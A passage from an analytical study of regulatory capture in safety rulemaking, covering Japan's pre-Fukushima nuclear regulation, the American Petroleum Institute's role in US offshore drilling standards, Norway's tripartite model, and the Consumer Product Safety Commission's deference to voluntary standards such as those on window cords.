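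The evidence from personal connections is also mixed. Gerald Hennenhöfer, who initialled the 2000 agreement for VIAG, later headed the ministry's reactor safety department and signed the new requirements. Moves from industry to regulator are a familiar warning sign of capture, but the text he signed was stricter than the one it replaced. The ministry attributed the ten-hour requirement to lessons from Fukushima. Japan's regulators had faced the same question about lost power two decades before that accident.

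### Japan's negotiations before the rules

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactor cores melted. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent investigation commission, usually called NAIIC. In its July 2012 report, NAIIC called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. A separate body, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), cites in its ten-year review NAIIC's view that TEPCO worked very closely with the regulatory agencies and had great influence over them.

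The utilities dealt with the regulators through their trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. No law gave it a vote on safety rules. The main regulator from 2001 was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission advised the government and wrote the guides used in licensing. Both could have acted without the federation's agreement, but NAIIC found that the utilities used the federation to oppose new requirements and to prolong talks with the regulators before anything became binding.

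NAIIC identified two motives for the companies' resistance to new rules, which could keep reactors idle while the companies made changes and could help people who were suing to close the plants. If a regulator announced that reactors needed more protection, a plaintiff could argue that existing reactors had too little. This gave the companies a reason to resist even cheap improvements if they were compulsory, while accepting some of them voluntarily.

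#### Long power loss

A reactor needs cooling after it shuts down, and most cooling systems need electricity. The Nuclear Safety Commission's 1990 design guide required plants to withstand a short loss of all alternating current, which in practice meant about 30 minutes. According to its commentary, designers did not need to consider a long loss, because they could expect someone to repair the power lines or emergency generators.

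The United States had adopted a stricter rule on such blackouts in 1988, and in 1991 the Japanese commission set up a working group to reconsider the question. Utility staff took part in its discussions. According to records the commission released in 2012, it asked the companies in 1992 to write down reasons why the guide need not cover a longer loss. In its 1993 report, the working group judged a long blackout unlikely in Japan, and the guide did not change until the accident.

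The utilities acted as an advisory body by supplying the reasons, but it is less clear that they dictated the conclusion, because officials who ask for arguments for a fixed answer have usually chosen that answer already.

The harm done by keeping the old guide is also uncertain. American plants typically had to show that they could cope with a blackout for four or eight hours, whereas the damaged units at Fukushima had no outside power for more than a week. The tsunami also flooded batteries and switchgear, and longer-lasting batteries in the same rooms would not have survived either. A rule that made companies plan seriously for a long blackout might have led them to move this equipment or bring in mobile generators, but a copy of the American rule would not have guaranteed it. Poor flood protection was the more direct failure. A report on the website of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator,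 lists TEPCO and NISA's failure to protect critical equipment from flooding first among the factors that made the accident worse.

#### Severe accidents

A severe accident goes beyond what designers planned for and damages the reactor core. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, regulators in several countries began to require preparations for such events. In May 1992 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission recommended such preparations but left them voluntary for operators. The ministry then in charge of regulation asked the operators to carry them out, and they had largely done so by 2002.

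The voluntary measures dealt mainly with equipment failures and human error inside the plant. They did not deal properly with earthquakes and tsunamis, which can disable several safety systems at once. Since the law did not require the measures, NISA had little basis for rejecting a plan as too weak.

NISA began to consider a binding rule in 2010 but had not imposed one by March 2011. NAIIC found that in the talks the federation sought to avoid expensive changes to existing reactors and anything that would weaken the companies' position in court. The old arrangement continued for as long as the two sides kept talking, so the federation did not have to defeat a proposal in public.

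### The regulator since 2012

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent. The authority is attached to the environment ministry instead of the economy ministry, and the law restricts its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. It conducts its main reviews of plants in public meetings, so a company that objects to a requirement usually has to do so on the record.

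Its new rules, which took effect in July 2013, made severe-accident measures compulsory, strengthened protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, and required plants to prepare for a long loss of power. Operators of existing reactors had to meet the rules before restarting, which ended the old practice of not requiring changes at plants that already had a licence. The companies could still argue and delay, but their reactors stayed shut while they did. In the bargaining model, the fallback had changed from operating under the old rule to not operating.

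The authority used this power in November 2024, when it rejected the restart of the Tsuruga 2 reactor because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it. This was its first refusal under the 2013 rules. In January 2026 it halted its review of the Hamaoka plant after Chubu Electric Power disclosed that it might have selected earthquake data improperly. The Hamaoka case also showed that the authority still depends on companies for much of the information it judges, a weakness that no change in appointments removes.

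Political pressure has had more effect on how long reactors may operate. The 2012 reform had limited them to 40 years for safety reasons, with one possible extension of up to 20. A 2023 law moved this limit out of nuclear safety legislation and made it a matter of energy policy, decided by the economy minister, who can exclude time that a reactor spent shut for reasons such as safety reviews. The commissioners accepted the change by four votes to one, after the authority's staff had held undisclosed meetings about it with economy ministry officials. The new system took full effect in June 2025. The authority must still approve a plan for managing ageing once a reactor has run for 30 years, and at least every ten years after that, so it can refuse to let an unsafe old plant keep running.

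### Capture, weak expertise or government policy

The German veto is easier for outsiders to see than the Japanese one. Anyone can read the voting rule, and unions, insurers and authorities sit on the KTA with the industry. The ministry can also write general requirements without a KTA vote. In Japan, residents and unions had no equivalent place in the federation's talks with the regulator. The law gave the decision to the regulator, which made it hard to see how much the companies' consent mattered.

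The case against the KTA is weak by Carpenter and Moss's test for proving capture. Operators have the means to block a standard and sometimes the motive, but the KTA kept revising its standards, and nobody has shown that a united industry vote pulled them away from the public interest. The 2000 promise is a better candidate, since the companies plainly sought protection from new requirements and got it in writing. Yet the ministry began work on stricter rules three years later. At most, the promise may have made the ministry slower or more cautious, which the long negotiations with the states could also explain.

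The evidence of capture is stronger for Japan than for Germany. The federation acted repeatedly, its motives are documented, and regulators omitted from their rules the kind of event that later destroyed the plant. NAIIC called the relationship regulatory capture.

One rival explanation is that the regulators knew too little. NAIIC found that NISA had far less expertise than the companies it supervised, and the rotation of officials between posts made expertise hard to build up. A regulator who cannot check a technical claim may accept it without wanting to please the industry. Germany had more expertise to draw on. Its government estimated in 2004 that supervision, including the work of outside experts, took 30 to 40 person-years per reactor each year, although it also warned that experienced officials were retiring and that budget cuts had left posts empty.

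The other explanation is government policy. Japanese governments of the period wanted more nuclear power, and officials had assured the public and the courts that the plants were already safe. A stricter rule would have contradicted those assurances, so the regulators had their own reason to avoid one. NISA's handling of an American order issued after the attacks of September 2001 supports this view. The order required plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to the Japanese utilities, so their federation cannot have vetoed them.

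Both explanations weaken the claim that the industry alone kept the rules lax, but Carpenter and Moss ask only whether it plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. It probably did for severe-accident measures, because NISA was at last considering a binding rule and the federation worked to limit it. Its effect on the power-loss guide is less certain, because the officials appear to have wanted the same result as the companies and needed them mainly to supply reasons for it.

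## Offshore drilling: an American lobby that wrote the standards, and Norway's three-sided alternative

In American offshore drilling, the oil industry's main lobby, the American Petroleum Institute (API), wrote many of the technical standards that the government then made law, whereas Japan's power companies bargained over rules that officials would write. API had no vote on federal rules and no legal power to stop the government from writing different ones.

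Oil companies founded the American Petroleum Institute (API) in 1919. Drillers bought pipe from different manufacturers, and the threads did not match, so in the 1920s API began publishing standards to make the parts fit together. It also represented the companies in Washington. By the time the government began to regulate offshore wells in detail, API's committees had the engineers and a large stock of finished standards.

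From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, regulated offshore drilling. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of their revenue. MMS often adopted API standards by reference, meaning that a regulation named a particular edition of a private standard and companies had to follow it. MMS could decline to adopt a standard, add requirements to it or write its own rule, but only API could change the standard itself.

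### Nineteen years to a safety management rule

A safety management system is a company's plan for finding hazards, controlling changes to equipment, training workers and checking that its precautions work. In July 1991 MMS proposed a model for such systems offshore. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), some companies asked MMS to wait until API had published a voluntary standard. MMS helped to write the standard, which was published in 1993 as Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75). In 1994 MMS said it would track for two years how many operators adopted RP 75 voluntarily. It concluded from surveys in 1995 and 1996 that operators were "well on their way", and put off deciding whether to make the plans compulsory.

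Voluntary use then declined. In 1998 operators responsible for 98 per cent of offshore production reported that they had a safety management system, but by 2006 the figure was about 60 per cent, according to BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), the final rule from the agency that replaced MMS. In 2009 only 54 per cent of operators had one, and some of those systems left out parts of RP 75. (The last figure counts companies, not production, so it does not show a further fall.)

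MMS returned to the subject in 2006 with a study of 310 incidents that had killed 13 people and injured 97. It traced most of them to weaknesses in hazard analysis, control of changes, operating procedures and the condition of equipment. In June 2009 it proposed making these four elements of a safety management system compulsory.

The industry objected strongly. At a workshop that September, the Offshore Operators Committee, a group of oil companies that included BP, compared the proposal to a hurricane, saying both were disruptive and costly to recover from. In a joint letter two weeks later, the Offshore Operators Committee and American Petroleum Institute (2009) found "no compelling reason" for a mandate. They noted that the offshore recordable injury rate had fallen from 3.39 in 1996 to 0.64 in 2008. They had also reviewed 33 accident investigations that MMS cited to support its rule.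 In 14 of these accidents the crew had lost control of a well, and the two groups did not see how a compulsory system would have changed the outcome.

They also asked MMS to exclude mobile drilling rigs like the Deepwater Horizon, because the oil companies that hired these rigs neither owned nor operated them, and other authorities already regulated them.

The letter offered three alternatives: keep the voluntary programme, start the consultation again, or require companies to follow RP 75 without MMS's extra paperwork. The two groups also thought that workers should analyse the hazards of a job before starting it, which RP 75 did not explicitly cover. They suggested that MMS make "a formal request to API" if it wanted this in the standard. MMS, a federal regulator, would thus have had to ask a lobby to change a text that MMS might later enforce.

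Some of the objections were reasonable. MMS had reworded parts of RP 75 in ways that could confuse companies already following it, and had given them only a year to comply. According to the letter, MMS itself had said at a 2003 meeting that the voluntary approach was working well. A company can also produce the required documents without making anyone safer.

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people. In October BOEMRE issued the compulsory rule. Most comments on the 2009 proposal had favoured a voluntary system, but BOEMRE replied that only a requirement would make every operator adopt one. It applied the rule to mobile rigs while they were drilling. It also made all of RP 75 binding, whereas MMS had proposed requiring only four of its elements, so the disaster gave API's text more legal force.

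An earlier rule might not have prevented the blowout. In its own letter to MMS, BP America (2009) opposed "extensive, prescriptive regulations" but said its operating system already contained every element of the proposal. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, had some modern safety practices in their corporate policies but did not apply them at Macondo. BP's risk assessment for the well did not consider a blowout. A compulsory system would have given inspectors grounds to look for such gaps, but MMS would also have needed inspectors able to recognise them.

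### What the commission found about API

President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill to investigate the disaster, and it reported in January 2011. Its chapter on the industry, *Changing Business as Usual*, acknowledged API's technical expertise but concluded that API's role as the industry's principal lobbyist "compromised" its ability to set reliable drilling standards. API regularly resisted government rules that might raise costs and favoured rules that left more to the industry.

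Industry representatives told the commission that API's proposed safety standards increasingly fell short of best practice. One said they expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. The commission did not name this person in the chapter, and the remark is an opinion rather than a measurement. Still, API works by consensus, and companies with the weakest practices have the most reason to withhold agreement from a demanding standard. Because the Interior Department relied on API's texts, any weakness in them could pass into federal rules.

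The commission also found that those rules contained no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement. Halliburton's cement mixture for Macondo had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. The rules also did not regulate the negative-pressure test, in which a crew reduces the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. API had also opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped the regulator identify risks.

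The evidence for capture is mixed on Carpenter and Moss's test. API's efforts to prevent a compulsory safety management rule are well documented and probably contributed to the delay. But MMS could have issued the rule at any time without API's consent, so API's influence was closer to informal prior consent than to a veto. MMS also had its own reason to avoid burdening the industry, because it had a duty to raise revenue from drilling, and RP 75 gave it a respectable alternative to regulation.

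### The American and European death rates

The commission reported that from 2004 to 2009 offshore workers died more than four times as often, per hour worked, in American waters as in European waters. The commission charted deaths per 100 million hours worked, so a rate of 5 would mean five deaths a year among 50,000 people working 2,000 hours each.

The chart used figures from two industry associations and a group of national regulators. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* gives the ratios:

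| Source of the figures | Years | Places compared | American rate as a multiple of the European |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Association of Drilling Contractors | 2004–09 | United States and Europe | 5 |
| International Association of Oil & Gas Producers | 2004–09 | North America and Europe | Nearly 4 |
| International Regulators' Forum | 2007–09 | United States and a group of Britain, Norway and the Netherlands | 8 |

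Many of the same companies worked on both sides of the Atlantic, so the commission attributed the difference to safety cultures and regulation. All three sources show a difference in the same direction, so a simple recording error is unlikely to explain it. But the rates are not adjusted for differences in the kind of work, and deaths are so rare that one bad accident can change a three-year figure considerably.

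Death rates are also a poor guide to the risk of a blowout, because they include ordinary accidents such as falls. (They do not include the 11 deaths on the Deepwater Horizon, which came later.) BP had reported that injuries and spills were down about 75 per cent since 1999, but the commission still judged that the company had neglected the systems that prevent disasters. The falling injury rate in the industry's 2009 letter is a poor guide for the same reason. American offshore work may well have become safer while remaining much more dangerous than European work.

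### API's defence

On the day the report came out, API director Erik Milito accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry" after reviewing one accident (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). He said the industry had already taken significant action to improve safety.

The better defence is that no one else had the expertise. The engineers who understand deepwater wells mostly work for oil companies and their contractors, and officials who wrote a standard without them could easily get it wrong. The commission accepted much of this and thought government experts were unlikely ever to match the industry's, partly because the government pays less. API also didn't write RP 75 alone. MMS and the Coast Guard took part, although the other contributors named in the joint letter were all industry associations.

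The need for industry engineers is not a reason for them to work through a lobby. The commission's preferred model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. In 2010 it had a budget of $99 million and about 400 employees, some on loan from the companies, and it matched industry pay. Its teams inspected every nuclear site every two years. At a private meeting each year, its president read out every site's grade to the companies' chief executives, and the industry's insurer charged less for sites with good grades. The institute supplemented the federal regulator's work and had no power to approve the regulator's rules.

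Oil companies would find this harder to copy. They are more numerous and varied than nuclear operators, drill in changing locations, and may not want competitors' engineers to see their technology. The commission still recommended a similar safety institute, provided that it operate separately from API.

### A new regulator and the Center for Offshore Safety

The government separated its conflicting functions. The Interior Department replaced MMS with BOEMRE soon after the blowout and moved revenue collection elsewhere. In October 2011 it gave offshore safety to a new agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). BSEE strengthened the safety management rule in 2013. Among other changes, it required independent auditors; companies had previously been allowed to use their own qualified staff.

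In 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety to promote safety management and share lessons from incidents, but placed it within API. The centre had its own governing board, which gave it some distance from API's lobbyists, but not the separation the commission had called essential. The campaign group Oil Change International had complained about such plans in *Compromised API set for key safety role*, shortly after the commission reported. BSEE later approved the centre as the body that accredits safety management auditors, which gave an arm of API a role in enforcing a rule based on API's text.

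In 2016 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board complained that API had not updated RP 75 since 2004. In RP 75, API told companies to reduce risks "where unacceptable" but did not define an acceptable risk, which left the decision to each company. The board wanted companies to be required to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, and BSEE to have the power to challenge those that did not. It also cited BSEE's audits as a sign that companies in the Gulf still did only the minimum needed to comply.

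API has since issued a new edition with more on risk management. BSEE (2025) planned to base its update of the federal rule on that edition, so API was still writing the basic text fifteen years after the disaster.

The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) reported that the rate of injuries causing lost work time had declined considerably over the previous decade. Injury rates also fell before the 2010 Macondo blowout, so the recent decline cannot show how far the risk of another such disaster has fallen.

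### Well-control rules from 2016 to 2026

A blowout preventer is a stack of heavy valves that can close a well in an emergency. In April 2016 BSEE issued a rule on blowout preventers, well design, cementing and monitoring. The timeline in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* and the industry's reaction indicate that the rule incorporated ten newer industry standards and was stricter than those standards in some places.

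After the Trump administration ordered a review, industry groups asked BSEE to remove the extra demands. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Rollback*, their presentation included the request "Eliminate any requirements that exceed API 53", API's standard for blowout preventers. Granting it would have turned an API standard that had served as a minimum into the most the government could require.

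BSEE relaxed the rule in May 2019. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) described the change as removing unnecessary burdens while maintaining safety. API supported it, and environmental groups sued. In September 2022, under President Biden, the department proposed stronger safety standards. Its announcement, *Interior Department Takes Steps to Strengthen Offshore Safety Standards*, said that the 2019 rule had "weakened certain safety provisions". BSEE restored or revised some of these provisions in August 2023.

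The second Trump administration ordered another review. In February 2026 BSEE proposed to give operators 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a blowout preventer failure. Operators would also no longer have to send BSEE the qualifications of the independent experts who certify their equipment, although BSEE could still ask for them. The public had until 25 March to comment.

These changes are smaller than those of 2019. API's power had limits, since BSEE tightened its rules under two presidents and loosened them under a third. API had no real veto, because BSEE did not need its consent to adopt the stricter rules of 2016. It had more success when an administration already wanted fewer rules and could conveniently set them at the level of API's standards.

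### Norway: unions at the table, but no veto

Norway's regulator discusses draft safety rules with both employers and unions. The American safety management rule has no such arrangement, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed weak support for three-sided cooperation as one of the rule's critical gaps.

The worst accident in Norway's offshore industry happened in March 1980, when the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed workers, capsized and killed 123 people. In the following years, Norway moved from detailed technical instructions towards rules that set safety goals and made companies responsible for showing how they met them. The regulator, known as the Petroleum Safety Authority from 2004 and the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority since 2024, brings employers' associations and unions together in a Regulatory Forum, where they can comment on planned rule changes before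 the formal public consultation. A separate Safety Forum, founded in 2001, discusses wider safety problems.

Neither employers nor unions can block a rule in these meetings, because the authorities can issue it over either side's objection. The meetings are therefore advisory and give neither side a pre-approval right. Both sides still have influence, because a regulator that overrides one of them can expect a public dispute and less cooperation later.

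Workers have firmer power over the work itself, because their elected safety delegates can stop a job they consider an immediate danger to life or health. The unions also have a role similar to the one Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for a public-interest group, though union members depend on the oil industry for jobs.

Norwegian companies still write many of the technical details. The industry developed its own standards, called NORSOK, and the regulator's guidelines refer to many of them. A company that follows a recommended standard can normally assume that it has met the corresponding requirement, and a company that prefers another method must show that the method is at least as good. But the law requires companies to reduce risk beyond the minimum unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company therefore cannot satisfy the law by meeting an industry standard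 as easily as it could under the American rule that the Chemical Safety Board criticised.

In January 2019 Norway's auditor general reported that the Petroleum Safety Authority's inspections had little effect on some companies' safety work. The authority did not always check that companies had corrected the faults it found, and it was slow to use its stronger sanctions. One of the auditors' cases was Goliat, an oil field in the Barents Sea with persistent safety problems. The findings suggest that a regulator accustomed to dialogue may go on talking when it should use its powers. Because the report was about supervision, it does not show that employers had weakened the rules in the Regulatory Forum.

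Norway has had no offshore disaster on the scale of the Kielland since 1980, but it has had some narrow escapes. In November 2004, gas escaped from a well beneath the Snorre A platform while more than 200 people were on board, but it did not catch fire. In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the crew of Gullfaks C lost control of a well, and the regulator found serious failures in the planning. In 2016, thirteen people died when a helicopter returning from an offshore platform crashed.

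The commission's comparison cannot show how much the unions' involvement contributed to safety, because the regulators' figures combined Norway with Britain and the Netherlands. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain had begun requiring each operator to submit a "safety case", a document that identifies an installation's major hazards and explains how the operator will control them. Several investigations of the Macondo disaster recommended this approach for American waters, and the National Academies still listed it among the proposed reforms in 2023.

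## Consumer products and new houses in the United States: deference by law and seats by contract

Offshore regulators could have written their own standards but chose to copy API's. For most consumer products, American law gives the regulator less choice. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) may not issue a safety rule if a voluntary industry standard would adequately address the danger and most firms are likely to follow it. Home builders gained their advantage by contract, through guaranteed seats on private committees that write model building codes.

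### The 1981 amendments

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972 to protect the public from unreasonable risks of injury. At first the commission had to invite outside groups to offer to write its standards, a procedure that Cheit (1990) calls "ill-fated" in *Setting Safety Standards*. Courts threw out several of its early rules, and it looked foolish for spending its effort on matchbook covers and swimming pool slides.

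In 1981 Congress amended the Consumer Product Safety Act to make the commission rely on voluntary standards where it could. Pan (2023), in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a federal appeals court opinion, sets out the test. The commission must hold back if two conditions are both met:

- following the voluntary standard would eliminate the risk of injury or adequately reduce it;
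- the industry is likely to comply substantially.

If either condition is not met, the commission may issue its rule, but it must first find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome requirement would be enough.

This differs from a veto because an industry can't stop a federal rule by refusing to act. It has to produce a standard of its own. It usually does so after the commission has shown an interest, when it knows roughly what the commission wants and can offer something less. Even a revision that falls short of "adequate" helps the industry, because the commission can no longer count the injuries it prevents as a benefit of the federal rule. The rule's estimated costs may fall too, since firms will already have made some of the changes, but the commission has to redo its analysis.

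In the bargaining model described earlier, the CPSC's backstop power is hard to use. The industry writes the first version of a safety standard, and the commission can replace it only after making its findings and defending them in court.

### Window cords

Young children can strangle themselves in the cords that raise and lower blinds. In 1996 the Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA) adopted a voluntary standard that limited the length of cords, required warning tags and eliminated cords ending in a loop. It has since revised the standard seven times. Consumer groups petitioned the CPSC for a binding rule in 2013.

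The 2018 revision required "stock" coverings, which manufacturers largely finish before sale, to be cordless, have cords that a child could not reach, or have only a short cord. It exempted "custom" coverings, which are made to a buyer's measurements, from this requirement. Custom products accounted for 44 per cent of units sold and a disproportionate share of revenue, with prices of up to $5,000 each. They came with a wand instead of a cord by default, but buyers could easily change this when they ordered.

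The CPSC counted at least 209 fatal and near-fatal strangulations involving window cords among children aged eight and under from 2009 to 2021. In 123 of them, it could not tell whether the covering was stock or custom. Public Citizen, a campaign group that represented supporters of a federal rule, says on its page *Window Covering Manufacturers Ass'n v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* that a cord within a child's reach is equally dangerous on either type.

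In January 2022 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed to apply the stock restrictions to custom coverings. The same month, WCMA presented its own revision. It also asked for 75 more days to comment on the federal proposal, but the commission refused, according to its *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022). WCMA approved its revision in August, and the commissioners unanimously approved the federal rule in November.

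| Custom coverings | Industry standard, 2018 | Industry standard, 2022 | Federal rule, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull cords | Available on request, up to 40 per cent of the covering's height | No free-hanging cords | No accessible cord longer than 8 inches |
| Continuous loops | Allowed with a device to hold the loop taut | Allowed with a stricter version of the device | Not allowed where a child could reach the loop |
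| Retractable cords | Allowed | Allowed with a wand and up to 36 inches of exposed cord | No more than 8 inches exposed, even when pulled |
| Start date | Already in force | June 2024 | 30 May 2023 |

The 2022 industry standard was an improvement, and the threat of a federal rule probably hastened it. But children could still reach some cords. Parents might not attach the tension device to the wall, and the commission knew of several injuries involving cord loops with the device installed.

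WCMA sued within days of the federal rule's publication. The court suspended the rule in January 2023 and struck it down that September, but rejected the industry's argument about deference. Pan accepted the CPSC's finding that the voluntary standard was inadequate. The commission could decide that the risk of strangulation should be eliminated, even if the industry had reduced it. The commission also did not have to consider WCMA's 2022 revision in its original proposal, when the revision was still a draft, so an industry cannot delay a federal rule indefinitely by announcing new drafts.

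The court struck the rule down for three other reasons. The CPSC had not published the incident reports behind its estimate of benefits, so the industry could not check them. It had also estimated the cost of changing custom products using average prices that came almost entirely from stock products, which are cheaper. And it had given the industry only 180 days to comply. At least 401 commenters said this was too short, and the commission's own staff recommended one or two years, but the commission relied on a single manufacturer who said 180 days would be enough.

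These were largely the commission's own mistakes. Its staff had told it that a later deadline would reduce safety very little, because old blinds take years to wear out anyway. It could have removed personal details from the incident reports and published the rest. But the act requires the cost-benefit analysis, which is hard to do well for an industry with some 1,900 manufacturers and retailers. The industry won without having to prove that its own standard was good enough.

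In *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule*, the Window Covering Manufacturers Association credits the voluntary standard with a significant fall in incidents and accuses the commission of circumventing the act. The Consumer Federation of America, which supported the rule in court, points out that children have continued to die, including a two-year-old in July 2023. Both can be right about safety, since a standard can prevent many deaths but still allow some that a stricter one would have prevented.

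The evidence for capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's test. WCMA clearly acted to stop a stricter rule, but whether the public lost as a result depends partly on the cost of making custom coverings safe, which the CPSC never estimated properly. The commission put the rule's benefits at about $23 million. If the true cost was far higher, WCMA's standard may have been close to the best rule by the commission's own figures, though many people would reject weighing the price of blinds against children's lives.

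Product Safety Letter's *Court Vacates CPSC Rule on Custom Window Coverings over Process* (2023) noted that the commission could write a replacement rule. The commission had already replaced a rule on small, powerful magnets that injure children who swallow them. According to Justia's *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025), a court struck down the first magnet rule in 2016 because of inadequate data, and industry groups also challenged the replacement.

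A second attempt at a rule on window cords became less likely in May 2025, when President Trump dismissed three of the five commissioners. WCMA had argued in its own case that the law protecting commissioners from dismissal was unconstitutional, but the court did not need to decide that. Unless the commission completes a new rule, the industry's 2022 standard sets the level of protection for custom coverings.

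The regulation of portable generators followed a similar course. These generators give off carbon monoxide, which can kill people who run them indoors. In 2016 the CPSC proposed to limit these emissions. Two years later, the manufacturers' association changed its voluntary standard to require a sensor that shuts the engine off when the gas builds up. The CPSC concluded that this standard would not prevent enough deaths and that too few generators met it. In 2023, more than six years after its first proposal, the commission issued a revised proposal instead of a final rule.

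### Cheit's case for private standards

Cheit, a political scientist, wanted to test the common belief that private standards are weak. He looked for dangers that both a public agency and a private body had regulated, so that he could compare each standard with a real alternative. He had few to choose from, because government standards covered only a small part of the field and some of them were private standards given the force of law, which would have made the comparison meaningless.

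From what remained, he chose private organisations with good reputations, to see what private standard-setting could achieve at its best. He ruled out standards written by ordinary trade associations, which he thought least likely to serve the public. He considered the CPSC close to the worst government example available, so he added two other agencies, the FAA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). He did 72 detailed interviews, mostly in 1984 and 1985.

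| Danger | Public rule | Private standard | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust explosions in grain elevators | OSHA: a limit of one-eighth of an inch of settled dust in priority areas | National Fire Protection Association (NFPA): general advice on dust, firm rules for equipment | Public on dust, private on some equipment |
| Fires in aircraft cabins | FAA: more extinguishers, and smoke detectors in lavatories | NFPA: still more extinguishers, but nothing on smoke detectors | Private on extinguishers |
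| Fires from woodstoves | CPSC: labels and instructions | Underwriters Laboratories (UL): fire tests, construction and labels | Private |
| Carbon monoxide from unvented gas heaters | CPSC: a compulsory shut-off device | Committee run by the American Gas Association's laboratories: the same device, but optional | Public on the device |

#### Grain elevators and aircraft

The grain elevator case supports the usual view of private standards. Settled dust turns a small explosion into a large one, and in one week of December 1977 explosions at grain elevators and feed mills killed 59 people. NFPA, whose members include firefighters, insurers and manufacturers, already had a standard. But its committee put much of the important material in an appendix, where it was only advice, partly because its members feared that firm requirements would help people who sued them after an explosion. OSHA insisted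 on a numerical dust limit that its inspectors could enforce. The industry fought the limit, and OSHA took ten years to issue its rule. A court then sent the limit back for OSHA to reconsider whether the industry could afford it.

Even here, NFPA was sometimes very strict. It required electrical equipment to be certified under dust conditions so extreme that Cheit thought they could not occur where the equipment would be used. In 1980 it moved several safeguards for bucket elevators, which lift the grain, from the appendix into the standard itself. Some committee members privately admitted that they were trying to forestall OSHA.

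In aviation, the private standard required more extinguishers than the public one. After a fire on an Air Canada flight killed 23 people in June 1983, Congress pressed the FAA to act, and the agency completed a rule less than ten months after first proposing it. The FAA official in charge of drafting the part on extinguishers did not know that NFPA had a standard until NFPA suggested that the agency adopt it. NFPA had already more than doubled the number of extinguishers it required and had banned the carbon dioxide type, which the FAA still allowed.

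Cheit attributed this strictness to the fire-safety engineers on NFPA's committee, who tended to favour more protection without weighing the cost. He doubted that either standard was worth its cost. He also found no evidence that American airlines or aircraft makers used NFPA's standard. This makes the standard weaker evidence for private regulation than the comparison of texts suggests, because it is easier to agree on a strict standard that few firms will have to follow.

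#### Woodstoves and gas heaters

The woodstove case is stronger because firms actually used the private standard. UL, a testing laboratory that manufacturers pay to certify their products, had certified woodstoves for over 25 years before it formally proposed its standard in 1978. Its engineers placed each stove at its manufacturer's specified distance from a wall and measured how hot the wall became. If the stove passed, its label gave that distance. The CPSC lacked the budget and skills for such tests, so it required only labels and instructions.

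Compliance with the private standard was also better. About 80 per cent of new stoves were certified to UL's standard when the CPSC proposed its labelling rule in 1980, up from roughly 10 per cent in 1978. At best, about 70 per cent of stoves later complied with the federal rule, and on less favourable assumptions well under half did. Building codes and insurers gave manufacturers strong reasons to go to UL for a certificate, whereas the CPSC had trouble even reaching many of the small family firms that made stoves.

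Neither UL nor the CPSC dealt with creosote, a flammable chimney deposit that caused about 60 per cent of woodstove-related fires by one of Cheit's figures. UL regarded creosote as the user's problem, and one of its engineers said that it would test for creosote if the industry asked and paid. This shows a limit of standards that depend on manufacturers' fees. The CPSC did not depend on such fees, but it wanted a simple rule that it could defend in court.

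In the fourth case, the private committee had improved gas heaters considerably. Between 1960 and 1980 it added automatic ignition, better shielding and lower surface temperatures, and the average price rose from about $50 to $180. But it made one safety device optional, though the device was cheap and European manufacturers had used such devices since 1961. The device shuts a heater off when oxygen runs low, which can mean that dangerous carbon monoxide is building up. The CPSC originally wanted to ban the heaters and learned of the device late. It then made the device compulsory, but later withdrew the rule after receiving many petitions from places that wanted to keep their own, different laws.

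#### What four pairs can prove

Cheit concluded that public standards were often stricter, but that private ones were not inherently too weak. Private bodies tended to act earlier and to keep revising their texts, while agencies tended to act once, after a disaster. He suggested that government concentrate on filling the gaps private bodies leave. The CPSC tried to do this for custom blinds, the largest gap in the industry's 2018 standard.

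Four pairs are too few to establish how private standards usually compare with public ones, and he did not choose them at random. The selection favoured reputable private organisations, and NFPA wrote two of the four private standards. The private organisations and the agencies also influenced each other. UL strengthened its labels in response to the CPSC, and NFPA moved some of its advice into the standard with OSHA in mind, so the agencies deserve some of the credit for the private standards.

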